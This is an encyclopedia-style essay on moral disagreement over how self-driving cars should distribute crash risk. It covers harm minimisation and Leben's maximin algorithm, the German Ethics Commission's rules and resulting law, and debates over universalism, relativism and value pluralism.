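# Moral disagreement over the decisions of self-driving cars: personal intuitions, cultural differences and value pluralism

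## What a self-driving car must decide and where people disagree

A self-driving car uses software to steer, accelerate and brake without a human driver. Traffic kills people, so whoever writes that software also decides, deliberately or by default, how much risk each person on the road bears. Newspapers began covering the subject around 2015. In 2018, Uber's experimental self-driving car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, the first pedestrian killed by such a car.

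People disagree about how self-driving cars should distribute danger. Some disagreements are about crash dilemmas, in which the car cannot avoid a collision and its action determines who is harmed. Others are about risk distribution, which is how a car's ordinary driving, such as its speed and the distances it keeps, divides the chance and severity of harm among road users. Traffic law settles many of these questions but leaves gaps. Pölzler (2021) noted in *The Relativistic Car* that driverless cars had been carrying riders in Phoenix for more than a year, although no law specified whom a car should hit when it must hit someone.

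### How software settles a moral question

Radar, laser sensors and cameras supply data to neural networks, which detect objects, classify them and predict where they will go. Mistakes at this stage can be fatal before the car applies any ethical rule. According to LaCroix (2022) in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, the Tempe car apparently kept reclassifying Herzberg as a vehicle, a person and some other object as she walked her bicycle.

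A planning program then picks a path. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) presents one whose code anyone can inspect. The program generates many possible paths. For each path, it calculates the risk to each road user by multiplying the probability of a collision by the harm the collision would do. It estimates that harm, on a scale from 0 to 1, from the masses, speeds, angle and point of impact. It does not consider age or gender. The program sets aside any path whose risk exceeds a fixed maximum, unless nothing better is available. It gives each remaining path a penalty score, follows the path with the lowest score, and repeats the process a moment later.

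The moral content sits in the cost. Comfort and travel time count towards it in normal driving and drop out in an emergency, which leaves only the cost of risk:

risk cost = *w*<sub>B</sub> × average risk + *w*<sub>E</sub> × inequality of risk + *w*<sub>M</sub> × greatest possible harm − *w*<sub>B</sub> × responsibility discount

Average risk is the total risk divided by the number of road users. Inequality is the average gap in risk between any two of them. The term for greatest possible harm measures the worst possible injury, however unlikely. The discount reduces how much a person's risk counts if they helped create it, for instance by breaking a traffic rule. Whoever sets the weights (the *w*s) decides how much extra total risk a more equal division is worth. Geisslinger and colleagues used equal weights in their simulations but did not recommend any particular weights, and thought that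 countries, cultures or even individuals might want different ones.

Such calculations usually settle small things, such as whether to overtake a cyclist now or wait, but even these decisions can affect people's safety. In Smithsonian magazine's *The Ethical Challenges Self-Driving Cars Will Face Every Day*, the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich points out that a car moving faster than walking pace may not be able to stop in time for a child who runs out at the last second. Nobody wants cars to move at walking pace, so every choice of speed trades some safety for mobility.

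*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) simulated 683 traffic scenarios with a planner that minimised either the car's own risk or the average of its own risk and everyone else's. Minimising the average raised the risk to the car by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered the risk to each other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%. These percentages would not carry over to a real street, because the other vehicles followed fixed paths and did not react to the car. Still, the results make it hard to describe a planner that minimises only its own car's risk as neutral.

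### The trolley problem, and what programming changes

The usual model for a crash dilemma predates self-driving cars. Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from a track with five workmen on it to a track with one. Most people think he should steer towards the one, but are appalled at a judge who has an innocent man executed to stop rioters from killing five hostages, though the numbers are the same. Foot argued that the duty not to injure people is stricter than the duty to help them. On her account, the driver will injure someone whatever he does, so he should injure as few as he can, whereas the judge would injure one man to help others. Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, replaced the driver with a bystander at a switch. A bystander who does nothing kills nobody and merely lets five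 people die, so on Foot's account he should leave the switch alone. Thomson thought that he may throw it, but that a surgeon may not cut up a healthy visitor to save five patients who need organs. The trolley problem is to explain why the bystander may act and the surgeon may not. It has no agreed solution, and Thomson herself later decided that the bystander may not throw the switch, as Lillehammer records in an essay collection also called *The Trolley Problem*.

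Unlike the bystander, who acts once, on the spot, and knows exactly who will die, a programmer writes a rule long in advance, for streets and people he doesn't know. The same rule runs in every car that carries the software. As Himmelreich puts it in Smithsonian magazine, "Algorithms become policy". Nor can a programmer plead, as a driver who swerves in panic can, that there was no time to think. In Stanford CIS's *Self-Driving Cars Will Teach Themselves to Save Lives—But Also Take Them*, the philosopher Patrick Lin stresses that writing the ethics in beforehand is a deliberate decision.

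Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, adds two differences. Trolley cases stipulate what will happen, while a car must rely on estimates. Philosophy teachers also tell their students to ignore blame and legal liability, which no manufacturer can do. The workmen on Foot's tracks are all equally innocent, but in a car accident one of the people in danger may have caused it by behaving recklessly, and many would say that this person should bear more of the risk.

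### The brake-failure example

One hypothetical case involves most of these complications. A self-driving car's brakes fail as it approaches a crossing where two adults are walking against the signal. If the car stays in its lane, each of them has a 50% chance of dying. If it swerves, they are safe, but the car's one passenger has an 80% chance of dying.

| | Stay in lane | Swerve |
|---|---|---|
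| People at risk | two pedestrians | one passenger |
| Chance of death | 50% each | 80% |
| Expected deaths | 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 | 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 |
| Survival chance of the worst-placed person | 50% | 20% |

In a hundred such failures, staying in lane would kill about 100 people and swerving about 80. Harm minimisation, which selects the action with the lowest total expected harm, therefore favours swerving, at least if only deaths count. The maximin rule favours staying in lane, because it selects the action that gives the worst-placed person the best chance of survival. Neither rule depends on the signal. Someone who thinks the pedestrians brought the danger on themselves has a further reason to favour staying in lane, while someone who thinks people who travel in heavy machines should bear the risk they create has a further reason to favour swerving.

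The formula of Geisslinger and colleagues gives an answer here only after somebody has chosen how to weight its terms, and sensors can't measure what those weights should be. If we count a death as a harm of 1 and leave out responsibility, the average risk over the three people is 0.33 if the car stays in lane and 0.27 if it swerves, while inequality is 0.33 if it stays and 0.53 if it swerves. The greatest possible harm is death either way, so that term makes no difference. The car therefore swerves only if average risk has more than three times the weight of inequality. With equal weights, it stays in lane.

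### Intuitions, theories and the status of moral truth

Many people will have an answer to the brake-failure example before they have an argument for it. A moral intuition is a judgment, made without conscious reasoning, that something is right or wrong. Ethical theories give reasons to accept or reject such judgments, but they start from different premises. In the Stanford CIS piece, Lin observes that a program that plays chess or Go has a clear goal, but in ethics one person may aim to save as many lives as possible and another to avoid responsibility for killing.

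Consequentialist theories hold that the right action is the one with the best results, and their simplest application to cars is to minimise harm. Deontology holds that some duties and rights bind us even when breaking them would lead to better results. A deontologist might refuse to sacrifice a passenger who would otherwise be safe, however many lives that was expected to save. Contractualists look for rules that everyone could agree to under fair conditions, such as not knowing whether they will be the passenger or a pedestrian.

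The maximin rule comes from contractualism, by way of the political philosopher John Rawls, but contractualists do not have to accept it. A person with an equal chance of being any of the three people in the example faces a 33% risk of death if the car stays on course and 27% if it swerves, so they might reasonably choose swerving.

These theories concern what to do, while a separate set of positions concerns the status of moral claims. Moral universalism is the view that moral truths hold for everyone, whatever their society believes. Moral relativism, in the version relevant to cars, is the view that the truth of a moral judgment depends on the beliefs of a society or culture, so swerving could be right for members of one society and wrong for members of another. Value pluralism is the view that there are several basic values, which can conflict and cannot all be reduced to one. Pluralists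 can also be universalists, since they may think that saving lives and treating people fairly matter everywhere but cannot be measured against each other on a common scale.

*A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (2025) describes everyday driving as balancing several, sometimes conflicting, values, and hardly anyone would deny this. Pluralism in this sense is the stronger claim that these values cannot always be converted into a single measure, such as human welfare. A consequentialist also balances speed against safety, but does so by converting both into a single measure.

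### Facts, interests and values

Cultures differ in what they say about crash dilemmas. The best-known evidence comes from the Moral Machine experiment, an online survey that gathered nearly 40 million responses. These differences concern what people believe, so they do not establish relativism, which is a claim about what makes moral beliefs true. Pölzler, who wants relativism taken seriously, says its defenders would still have to show that the differences are moral and do not come from different factual beliefs. They would also have to rule out better explanations, such as bias or bad reasoning in some societies, and show that relativism explains the differences better than nihilism, the view that there are no moral truths. The philosopher Natalie Gold, whose survey of the cross-cultural studies Lillehammer summarises, agrees that cultural difference is consistent with some cultures having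 a better grasp of the moral facts, though she leans towards a different reading.

Disagreement does not establish pluralism, since people can disagree over two values when only one of them is basic. Nor would agreement refute it. LaCroix argues that when a program matches the average survey answer, this shows only that it matches opinion.

People can also disagree about facts rather than values. Two people who both want the fewest deaths may give opposite answers to the brake-failure example because one doubts the 80% figure, a dispute that crash data could in principle settle. Some cultural differences may also be about facts. Experts quoted in *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) want cars to adapt to local habits, and one notes that assumptions about right of way vary with the traffic environment. Giving way differently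 in two cities may serve safety in both, because drivers in each expect different things.

A person's principles can conflict with their own interests. Nyholm reports that survey respondents want other people's cars to minimise overall harm but want their own car to protect its passengers. Such a person can agree that swerving is right and still refuse to ride in a car that would do it. More ethical argument is unlikely to help, because the person already accepts the conclusion.

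If two people accept the same figures and neither expects to be in the car, any remaining disagreement is over values. One may want the car to swerve because fewer people would die, while the other thinks that people who cross against the signal should bear the danger they created. Better crash statistics would not show either of them to be wrong. An answer of "stay" or "swerve" does not reveal whether people disagree about facts, self-interest or values, and these disagreements call for different remedies.

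Five responses to the disagreement have serious defenders. Some universalists would identify the best-justified ethical framework and apply it in every country. Relativists would have each car follow the moral beliefs of the society in which it drives. A third response is to let people choose, either democratically by vote or, in the libertarian version, through a setting that each owner controls. Defenders of public justification, many of them motivated by value pluralism, require binding rules to rest on reasons that people with different moral outlooks can accept. The last group thinks that crash dilemmas, which may hardly ever occur, are the wrong question and that the focus should be on managing risk, as Noah Goodall's *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) argues.

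## The view that one justified framework should apply everywhere

Universalists such as the philosopher Derek Leben would apply the best-justified ethical framework in every country. In *Ethics for Robots*, Leben (2019) compares moral problems to engineering problems such as building a bridge. An engineer can learn from the bridges of ancient China, India and the Americas, but whether a bridge stands up does not depend on the tradition it comes from. Leben thinks moral answers are likewise "transcendent of culture".

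### Popularity and borders

The main argument for the view is that a belief does not become right because many people hold it. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, discuss the naturalistic fallacy, the mistake of inferring what is right solely from how things are. The fact that few people are honest, for example, does not imply that dishonesty is ethical. Adding the premise that machines ought to reflect the values people display would make such inferences valid, but Kim and colleagues reject that premise because whole societies have practised and condoned slavery and racism. Leben makes the same point about machine learning, arguing that a program modelled on a respected citizen of Aristotle's homeland would probably learn to approve of owning slaves.

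The designers of the Moral Machine survey left race out of their scenarios, which Kim and colleagues regard as an ethical choice in its own right. Someone who defends following the majority might reply that nobody wants to program cars with racist preferences. But anyone who discards those preferences and keeps the rest is applying a moral standard that did not come from the survey. That standard needs a justification, and it may also rule out some of the preferences the designers kept, such as a preference for saving people of high social status.

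Universalists also object to a person's protection changing at a border. A pedestrian can cross the Rhine by footbridge from Kehl in Germany to Strasbourg in France. If cars in one city gave old people's lives less weight than cars in the other, a seventy-year-old could lose some protection by walking across, although nothing about her had changed. Countries can reasonably choose their own speed limits and which side of the road to drive on, but universalists think they can't choose how much a life counts in the same way.

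One framework can require cars to behave differently in places where the facts differ because, as Kim and colleagues note, ethical rules almost always have the form "if the facts are such-and-such, do A". For example, a rule that limits the risk to pedestrians might require a car to drive more slowly in a city where people often step into the road.

These arguments count against treating a majority as a moral authority, but they do not show that any particular rule is right, so a universalist still has to find one.

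### Harm minimisation: the case for swerving

In the brake-failure example, harm minimisation favours swerving because the expected deaths are 0.8, compared with 1.0 for staying in lane. It would favour swerving at any risk to the passenger short of certain death, which would make the totals equal.

The rule of minimizing expected deaths is appealing because it counts everyone equally. If programmers make a car stay in its lane when swerving would lower the expected number of deaths, they owe an explanation to the additional people who die.

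The economist John Harsanyi gave a contractualist argument that leads to a similar rule. He imagined self-interested people choosing how to distribute benefits before they know who they will be. Leben illustrates the reasoning with a group of six who can either give everyone 10 units of a good or give one person 120 units and the others nothing. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the six can expect an average of 10 units from the equal division and 20 from the unequal one. On Harsanyi's view, a rational person chooses the unequal division. The same reasoning favours swerving in the brake-failure example.

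### Leben's algorithm: the case for staying in lane

Leben set out a rival procedure two years before the book, in *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017). It uses the same kind of estimates as harm minimisation but never adds them together. In the brake-failure example, the car would use the following chances of survival.

| | Stay in lane | Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| First pedestrian | 50% | 100% |
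| Second pedestrian | 50% | 100% |
| Passenger | 100% | 20% |
| Lowest chance in the column | 50% | 20% |

The software picks the action with the higher figure in the bottom row, so the car stays in its lane.

If swerving gave the passenger a 50% chance of survival, the lowest figure would be 50% either way, and the algorithm would need a way to break the tie. Philosophical Disquisitions' *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017) explains that the original algorithm removes all the tied values, compares what is left, and chooses at random if it still finds no difference. Here only 100% would remain under both actions, so it would choose at random. In the book, Leben removes only one tied value from each side. Staying would then leave a second pedestrian with a 50% chance, while swerving would leave nobody below 100%, so the car would swerve. The later version therefore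 takes into account the number of people affected, but only among people who face equal losses.

The book also measures how much each person loses compared with their situation beforehand. This makes no difference here if all three people were safe before the brakes failed. In that case, the largest loss is 50 percentage points if the car stays and 80 if it swerves.

Leben's argument for the rule begins with the device Harsanyi used, which John Rawls called the original position. People choose rules behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides who they are. Unlike Harsanyi, Leben wants a thick veil, which hides even how many people will end up in each position. Without that information nobody can calculate an average, and he thinks a self-interested person would then play safe by making the worst position as good as possible.

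This step is open to doubt, because the veil is meant to stop people from favouring themselves, and knowing that two pedestrians and one passenger are in danger does not tell anyone which of the three they will be. Leben himself describes people behind the veil as having an equal chance of being anyone, and someone who knows that can work out their odds once they know the numbers. He replies that the veil's purpose is to produce cooperation, and that a person who knew that only one citizen in fifty was paralysed would have less reason to care about that citizen.

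Leben also has an argument that does not rely on the veil. He thinks morality developed to solve problems of cooperation, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. In that game, each of two prisoners gets a shorter sentence by informing on the other, whatever the other does, but they serve five years each if both inform and only two each if both keep silent. According to Leben, adding up benefits fails to produce cooperation in some versions of this game, while the maximin rule, with its procedure for ties, succeeds in every cooperation game. Even if he is right, a crash dilemma is not a cooperation game, because once the brakes have failed, the passenger and the pedestrians have no mutually beneficial arrangement to reach. Someone could therefore accept the maximin rule for cooperation and still reject it for crashes.

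### What each rule costs

The maximin rule can require a car to cause many more deaths in order to slightly improve the worst-placed person's chance of survival. Philosophical Disquisitions describes a car that can brake and hit four pedestrians, leaving each a 5% chance of survival, or swerve into a wall, leaving its passenger a 1% chance. The rule favours hitting the pedestrians, which results in about 3.8 expected deaths instead of about 1. If the pedestrians had the 1% chance and the passenger the 5%, the car would swerve. The choice therefore depends on a difference of four percentage points, which is probably smaller than the error in any real estimate.

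Leben answers that any moral rule has counterintuitive results if a machine follows it consistently. Harm minimisation is one example. Suppose a car can expose a hundred people to a 1% chance of death each or expose one person to a 99% chance. The totals are 1.0 and 0.99 expected deaths, so harm minimisation requires the car to expose one person to almost certain death to spare a hundred people a small risk. Many would think the one person has a much stronger complaint than any of the hundred, and the maximin rule respects that complaint.

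Both rules can also work against people who protect themselves. A car that must hit one of two motorcyclists will do less expected harm by hitting the one with a helmet, who is more likely to survive. Leben thinks it silly to worry that people will stop wearing helmets, because ordinary crashes are far more common than crash dilemmas. He also denies that the car "targets" anyone, since harming the rider is not part of its purpose. The first reply is convincing, but the second does little to answer the complaint about fairness, because the careful rider is still the one who gets hit.

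### The German Ethics Commission

Germany made the main official attempt to put such a framework into practice. In 2016 its transport minister appointed a fourteen-member commission chaired by Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge. The members included philosophers, lawyers, engineers, a Catholic auxiliary bishop, and executives of Daimler and Volkswagen. *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (German Federal Ministry of Transport and Digital Infrastructure, 2017) sets out the commission's twenty rules.

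Rule 7 puts human life before animals and property. If a car can prevent an injury to a person by damaging a parked car or hitting a dog, it must be programmed to do so. The commission recognized that people could still be hurt if a collision with property ruptured a road tanker or cut the power to a large city. It adopted the rule anyway because current technology could follow it and it would prevent the most harm in most cases.

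Rule 9 prohibits any distinction between potential victims by personal features, such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. It therefore excludes a preference for saving the young, which many respondents to the Moral Machine survey expressed. The rule also forbids offsetting victims against one another, although general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". Under its last sentence, people who take part in creating the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who do not.

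The commission based these rules on human dignity, which Article 1 of the German constitution protects. In 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court had ruled on a law that allowed the air force to shoot down a hijacked passenger plane. The court held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others, because that would treat them as mere instruments. The commission followed this reasoning and concluded that a car's software may not sacrifice one person to save several.

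Dignity did not always rule out considering the number of victims, however. The court had considered identifiable people on a particular plane, while a programmer does not know who will be in a future crash. The commission compared programming the car to compulsory vaccination, which may seriously harm a few people who cannot be identified beforehand, but is in everyone's interest because it reduces the overall risk. Software that minimises the number of victims could be acceptable on the same grounds if it lowered the risk to every road user equally. A rule that generally protected groups of pedestrians at the expense of lone passengers would not meet this condition, since some people ride in cars much more than others.

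The members did not fully agree on what should happen when several people are already in immediate danger and the car can save only some of them. They thought it reasonable to demand as few deaths as possible, but recommended more research. Rule 8 goes further and states that no one can program a choice between one life and another in a way that is beyond ethical question.

In the brake-failure example, a programmer who wanted to comply with the rules could defend either swerving or staying in lane. Rule 7 does not apply, because only human lives are at stake, and under rule 9 the car may not take into account whether the passenger is older than the pedestrians. The permission to reduce the number of injuries supports swerving, and so does the protection of outsiders, if people on foot count as outsiders to the risks of motor traffic. The prohibition on offsetting victims supports staying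 in lane, as does the commission's view that nobody has a duty to sacrifice their life for others, even when there is no other way to save them.

### From ethical rules to law

The German government adopted an action plan to implement the rules in August 2017, as Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving* reports. Legislation followed in 2021. The government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes*, was meant to move driverless vehicles from trials into regular operation, at first within defined areas.

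The law added section 1e to the Road Traffic Act, which lists what a vehicle must be able to do before it may drive itself. The vehicle must have an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If the system cannot avoid harming one thing or another, it must take account of their relative importance and give human life the highest priority. If it cannot avoid endangering one human life or another, it may not weigh them by personal features. This is the 2021 wording. The Bundestag passed further changes to the Act in March 2026 with the *Entwurf eines Fünften Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2026).

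Section 1e thus requires manufacturers to follow rule 7 and the first part of rule 9. It has no rule on whether two lives outweigh one, and it omits the commission's sentence about outsiders. A company that programmed its cars to spare the younger of two pedestrians would break the law, but the section does not specify whether the car with failed brakes should stay in its lane or swerve.

Like Germany, the European Union forbids weighing lives by personal characteristics, in its Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 on the approval of fully automated vehicles. The regulation also says that a vehicle may not put the protection of people inside it above that of people outside. A group of independent experts had given the European Commission non-binding recommendations on fairness and road safety in Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues (2020), *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*.

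Elsewhere, regulators have mostly relied on general safety standards. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving*, examined UN, EU, German and British rules. UN Regulation 157, which covers cars that drive themselves but may hand control back to a driver, treats a risk as unreasonable if it exceeds that of a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also uses careful and competent human drivers as its benchmark. Such standards limit the total danger but leave largely open how it is distributed. The United States has a mixture of federal and state rules, and Chen, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving*, find no unified international norms. The prohibition on personal features is now European law, but it falls short of a universal framework.

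### Justified frameworks that contradict one another

Serious arguments support both harm minimisation and the maximin rule, but the two require opposite actions in the brake-failure example. They conflict whenever the passenger's risk from swerving is above 50% and below 100%. An instruction to "follow the justified framework" doesn't help a programmer who has good reasons for both.

Careful reasoning can even increase disagreement. In *Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, the philosopher Lara Buchak starts from the original position, like Harsanyi and Rawls, but arrives at a view between theirs, in which everyone's well-being matters but that of the relatively worse off counts for more. We can apply a simplified version to the brake-failure example by treating each person's chance of survival as their well-being. If the chances are weighted three, two and one, from the worst-placed person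 to the best-placed, staying in lane scores 3.5 and swerving 3.6, so the car swerves. If the worst-placed person's weight rises to four, staying scores 4.0 and swerving 3.8, so the car stays. Three theorists have thus used the same thought experiment to defend three different principles, and Buchak's can support either action depending on the weights, which the thought experiment does not obviously determine.

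Universalists also disagree about which facts a car may use. Leben would let the software use a person's age and size to estimate their chance of survival, because a frail person is more likely to die from the same impact. He excludes social facts such as race, religion and occupation. Germany's Rule 9 also prohibits distinctions by age and physical constitution, so a car that braked harder for a frail pedestrian than for a robust one might be acceptable to Leben but violate the German rule. Which approach treats people equally depends on whether equality means ignoring their differences or giving them the same chance of survival.

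The disagreement extends to what justifies a framework. Leben evaluates moral theories by how well they solve the problem of cooperation that morality evolved to solve. Kim and colleagues deny that evolution could show a norm to be valid, and derive their principles from the logical structure of action. Leben does not claim that whatever evolved is right, but he still needs a premise that connects solving the problem with acting rightly. He allows readers who reject that connection to read his book as about "cooperation for robots", but those readers would have no reason to regard his algorithm as the morally correct one.

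Experts can disagree about a question that has an answer, so their disagreement doesn't show that no framework is correct. But it does weaken the proposal to apply one framework everywhere. *Autonomous Driving and Public Reason* (Brändle and Schmidt, 2021) describes liberal democracies as containing several reasonable but incompatible moral doctrines. If so, a government that imposed one framework as justified would override citizens who had made no evident mistake. Even the German commission worried about a paternalistic state that prescribes the "correct" ethical choice in matters of life and death. Drivers could also refuse to buy cars that might sacrifice them, however good the argument for doing so.

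### Ruling options out

Universalists can respond with the weaker claim that we can know some rules are unacceptable even if we cannot identify the best one. Similarly, a doctor who is unsure which of two drugs is better can be certain that a third is poison. Kim and colleagues offer a version of this approach. They treat ethical principles as necessary conditions, so an action that fails any one of them is wrong, and we need observation to find out whether an action meets them.

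The approach can rule out particular rules. In 2016 a Mercedes-Benz manager, Christoph von Hugo, said that if a car could be sure of saving only one person, it should save the one inside. The company might have turned this into a rule of always protecting the passenger. If one path carries a 10% risk for the passenger and none for a cyclist, and another carries no risk for the passenger and an 80% risk for the cyclist, harm minimisation and the maximin rule both require the first path, but the passenger-first rule requires the second. Someone who cannot decide between harm minimisation and maximin can therefore still reject the passenger-first rule. They can also reject rules that put property before life or count a person's death as less bad because of their race. Local popularity would not justify any of these rules, so the universalist can still hold that majorities and borders do not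 settle what is right.

The approach has limits, though. Serious frameworks exclude fewer options than it may seem. Most people would probably forbid age as a criterion, but a consequentialist who counts years of life instead of deaths has a reason to save the young, and Philosophical Disquisitions reports that Leben's algorithm could include such a measure. Necessary conditions can also exclude too much. Kim and colleagues include both maximising utility and respecting autonomy among their principles. If the first forbids staying in lane and the second forbids driving a passenger into a wall without consent, no permissible action remains, even though the car must do something.

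The brake-failure example is hard because both options pass any test that most universalists would accept. Staying in lane and swerving each rest on a respectable principle, and neither depends on contempt for anyone. A manufacturer that has ruled out every indefensible rule must still program the car to do one or the other.

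## The view that cars should follow local moral beliefs

According to relativists, a manufacturer that must choose between staying in lane and swerving should make the car do what people in the place where it is driving believe to be right. Pölzler called this the "relativistic car". He did not endorse it, but he thought most philosophers writing about self-driving cars had assumed universalism without arguing for it, and he wanted them to examine the alternative.

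The relativistic car would obey local traffic law and follow the society's dominant moral beliefs where the law leaves a gap. The beliefs of the manufacturer's country, the owner's beliefs and local habits would not count. In a city where drivers rarely stop at crossings but believe that they should, the car would stop. The experts interviewed for *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* made a different recommendation, that cars adapt to local customs, but they warned against copying unsafe ones.

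### A border that reverses the decision

Suppose that two neighbouring societies both want cars to minimise expected deaths, but give less weight to people who cross the road illegally. Call this weight *w*, where 1 means that a pedestrian who ignores the signal counts as much as anyone else and 0 means that the pedestrian does not count at all. In the brake-failure example, the weighted expected deaths from staying in lane are then 2 × 0.5 × *w* = *w*. For swerving, the figure is 0.8, because the passenger has broken no rule and so gets full weight. The car therefore stays in its lane if *w* is below 0.8 and swerves if it is above 0.8.

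| | Society A (*w* = 0.7) | Society B (*w* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted cost of staying | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Weighted cost of swerving | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| What the car does | stays in lane | swerves |

A car that drove from society A to society B would reverse its decision at the border. The societies hold fairly similar views, but the car can only stay or swerve, so a small difference in opinion can change who is likely to die.

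Pölzler gives the example of a boy crossing against the signal and an adult crossing legally. In the Moral Machine survey, respondents in a group of countries that included China gave less weight to sparing the young than respondents in a group that included Russia. A car that follows local moral beliefs should therefore give less weight to sparing the boy after it crosses from Russia into China.

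It is less obvious why a car should follow the moral beliefs of the place where it is driving. In the version of relativism that Pölzler considers, the truth of a moral judgment depends on the beliefs of the society making it. German beliefs might therefore seem relevant when a German engineer judges how a car should behave in China. Pölzler chooses the local society because its members' lives depend on the car's programming. That reason is sensible, but it relies on a moral principle about who should have a say, and a relativist cannot assume that every society accepts that principle.

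### The argument from moral diversity

Pölzler's first argument for taking relativism seriously is based on the many moral disagreements between cultures. If moral truths held for everyone, at least one side would be wrong in each of these disagreements. Relativists find it hard to believe that whole cultures make so many moral mistakes. They think a better explanation is that each culture has its own moral truth.

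Some of these disagreements may come from different local conditions rather than different basic values. Caroline Lester's New Yorker article, *A Study on Driverless-Car Ethics Offers a Troubling Look Into Our Values* (2019), reports that Moral Machine players were more inclined to sacrifice jaywalkers in countries with a strong rule of law, such as Germany and Japan. But two societies could share the principle that people who needlessly create a danger should bear more of it. Someone who walks against a red light has needlessly created a danger if crossings are frequent and the signals work, but may have had little choice if the lights are often broken. The two societies could therefore give jaywalkers different weights, such as 0.7 and 0.9, by applying the same principle to different streets, and a universalist could program cars to do the same.

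Even if a difference in values remains, whole cultures may be wrong. Whole cultures have been wrong about the causes of disease, and people who profit from a practice such as slavery have a motive to think it permissible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004), relativists reply that two societies may start from such different moral frameworks that neither has made a mistake of fact or logic. But giving each culture its own truth does not explain the deadlock between harm minimisation and the maximin rule, because Harsanyi and Rawls, who disagreed about them, both taught at American universities.

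Relativism also risks implying that the two sides do not disagree at all. If "swerving is right" means only that it is right by the standards of society B, then people in society A who call it wrong by their own standards are not contradicting anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to two people in different places, one saying that the sun is shining and the other that it is not. Yet most people who argue about whether a car should swerve seem to think they disagree. A relativist can answer that people ought to think about morality differently, but then relativism no longer describes how they already think.

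### The argument from ordinary moral thinking

Pölzler's second argument starts from the premise that an account of moral concepts should fit the way ordinary people use them. He argues that experiments suggest many people do not regard moral truth as the same for everyone. If so, relativism has some initial support.

In one of the experiments he cites, by the philosopher Hagop Sarkissian and colleagues, participants considered two people who disagreed about whether it was wrong for a man to test a new knife by stabbing a passer-by. They rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that at least one of the two must be mistaken. The average fell from 5.4 when both were American to 4.4 when one came from a remote Amazonian tribe, and to 3.2 when one was an alien with a very different psychology.

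Sousa, Allard and colleagues (2021), in *Folk Moral Objectivism*, suggested instead that participants may have assumed that the tribesman thought the stabbing was a ritual, or that the alien did not know that stabbing hurts. The researchers therefore stated that the victim was innocent and unwilling. They also used a case in which a father kills his child, described as healthy, because he finds the child unattractive. With these changes, 74% of participants said that only the American who condemned the act was correct when the other judge came from the tribe, compared with 82% when both judges were American and 53% when the other judge was the alien. In a further experiment, which used only the stabbing, the figure for the alien was at least 70% when it understood that being stabbed hurts people, and 48% when it did not. Moss, Montealegre and colleagues (2025), in *Signaling (in)tolerance*,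 found this criticism of the earlier experiment convincing.

These acts are much more clearly unjust than anything in the brake-failure example. In another experiment by Sousa and colleagues, 92% of participants agreed that a tribesman who suffocated his healthy child for being unattractive did wrong whatever his culture believed. Only 37% agreed when the child was dying of a contagious disease. People may therefore be less inclined to think there is one right answer about the car than about the stabbing. But some of the participants who did not condemn the second killing may have thought it permissible everywhere, which is not a relativist view.

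Pölzler's own study with the psychologist Jennifer Cole Wright seems the most favourable to his argument. Pölzler and Wright (2019), in *Anti-Realist Pluralism*, analysed answers from 117 people recruited online or at an American college. Of the answers about morality in general, 77% rejected objective moral truth, as did 89% of those about particular issues, such as abortion or the death penalty. But only 36% of the general answers and 24% of the particular ones expressed cultural relativism, the view needed to justify a relativistic car. For particular issues, the most common view, at 42%, was that moral truth depends on the individual. The design may also have inflated the share of answers rejecting objective truth, because most tasks offered four ways to reject it and only two ways to accept it.

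Such surveys may not measure beliefs about moral truth. Bush and Moss (2020), in *Misunderstanding Metaethics*, argue that most participants do not understand the questions as the researchers intend. Moss and colleagues suggest that people may give relativist answers to show that they tolerate disagreement. In their experiments, participants did regard relativists as more tolerant and empathic, but telling participants that someone would evaluate them did not affect their own answers.

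Neither argument comes close to showing that relativism is true, and Pölzler thinks we cannot be sure whether it is. He therefore gives considerable weight to practical consequences.

### Four choices the proposal leaves open

The designers of a relativistic car would first have to decide what counts as a culture. It could be a group of countries, such as those the Moral Machine researchers identified, or a region as small as Bavaria. With large groups, cars might need only two settings for the importance of sparing the young, but with small ones they might need thousands. Suppose that *w* is 0.75 in a country but 0.85 in one of its regions. A car in that region would stay in its lane if it used the country's value but swerve if it used the region's.

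The programmers would also need to define a majority. If 60% of a society thinks *w* should be 0.9 and 40% thinks it should be 0.3, most people want the car to swerve. But the average weight is only 0.66, so a car that used the average would stay in its lane. If a belief needed two-thirds support to count as dominant, this society would have no dominant belief, and the car would have no instruction.

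Relativists say that only moral beliefs count, but it can be hard to tell which beliefs are moral. A person who says that the car should stay on course might think this is morally right, be repeating what they know about traffic law, or want to be safe in their own car. Philosophers disagree about how to distinguish morality from convention or preference, so a survey that asks for moral beliefs cannot assume that everyone will understand the term in the same way.

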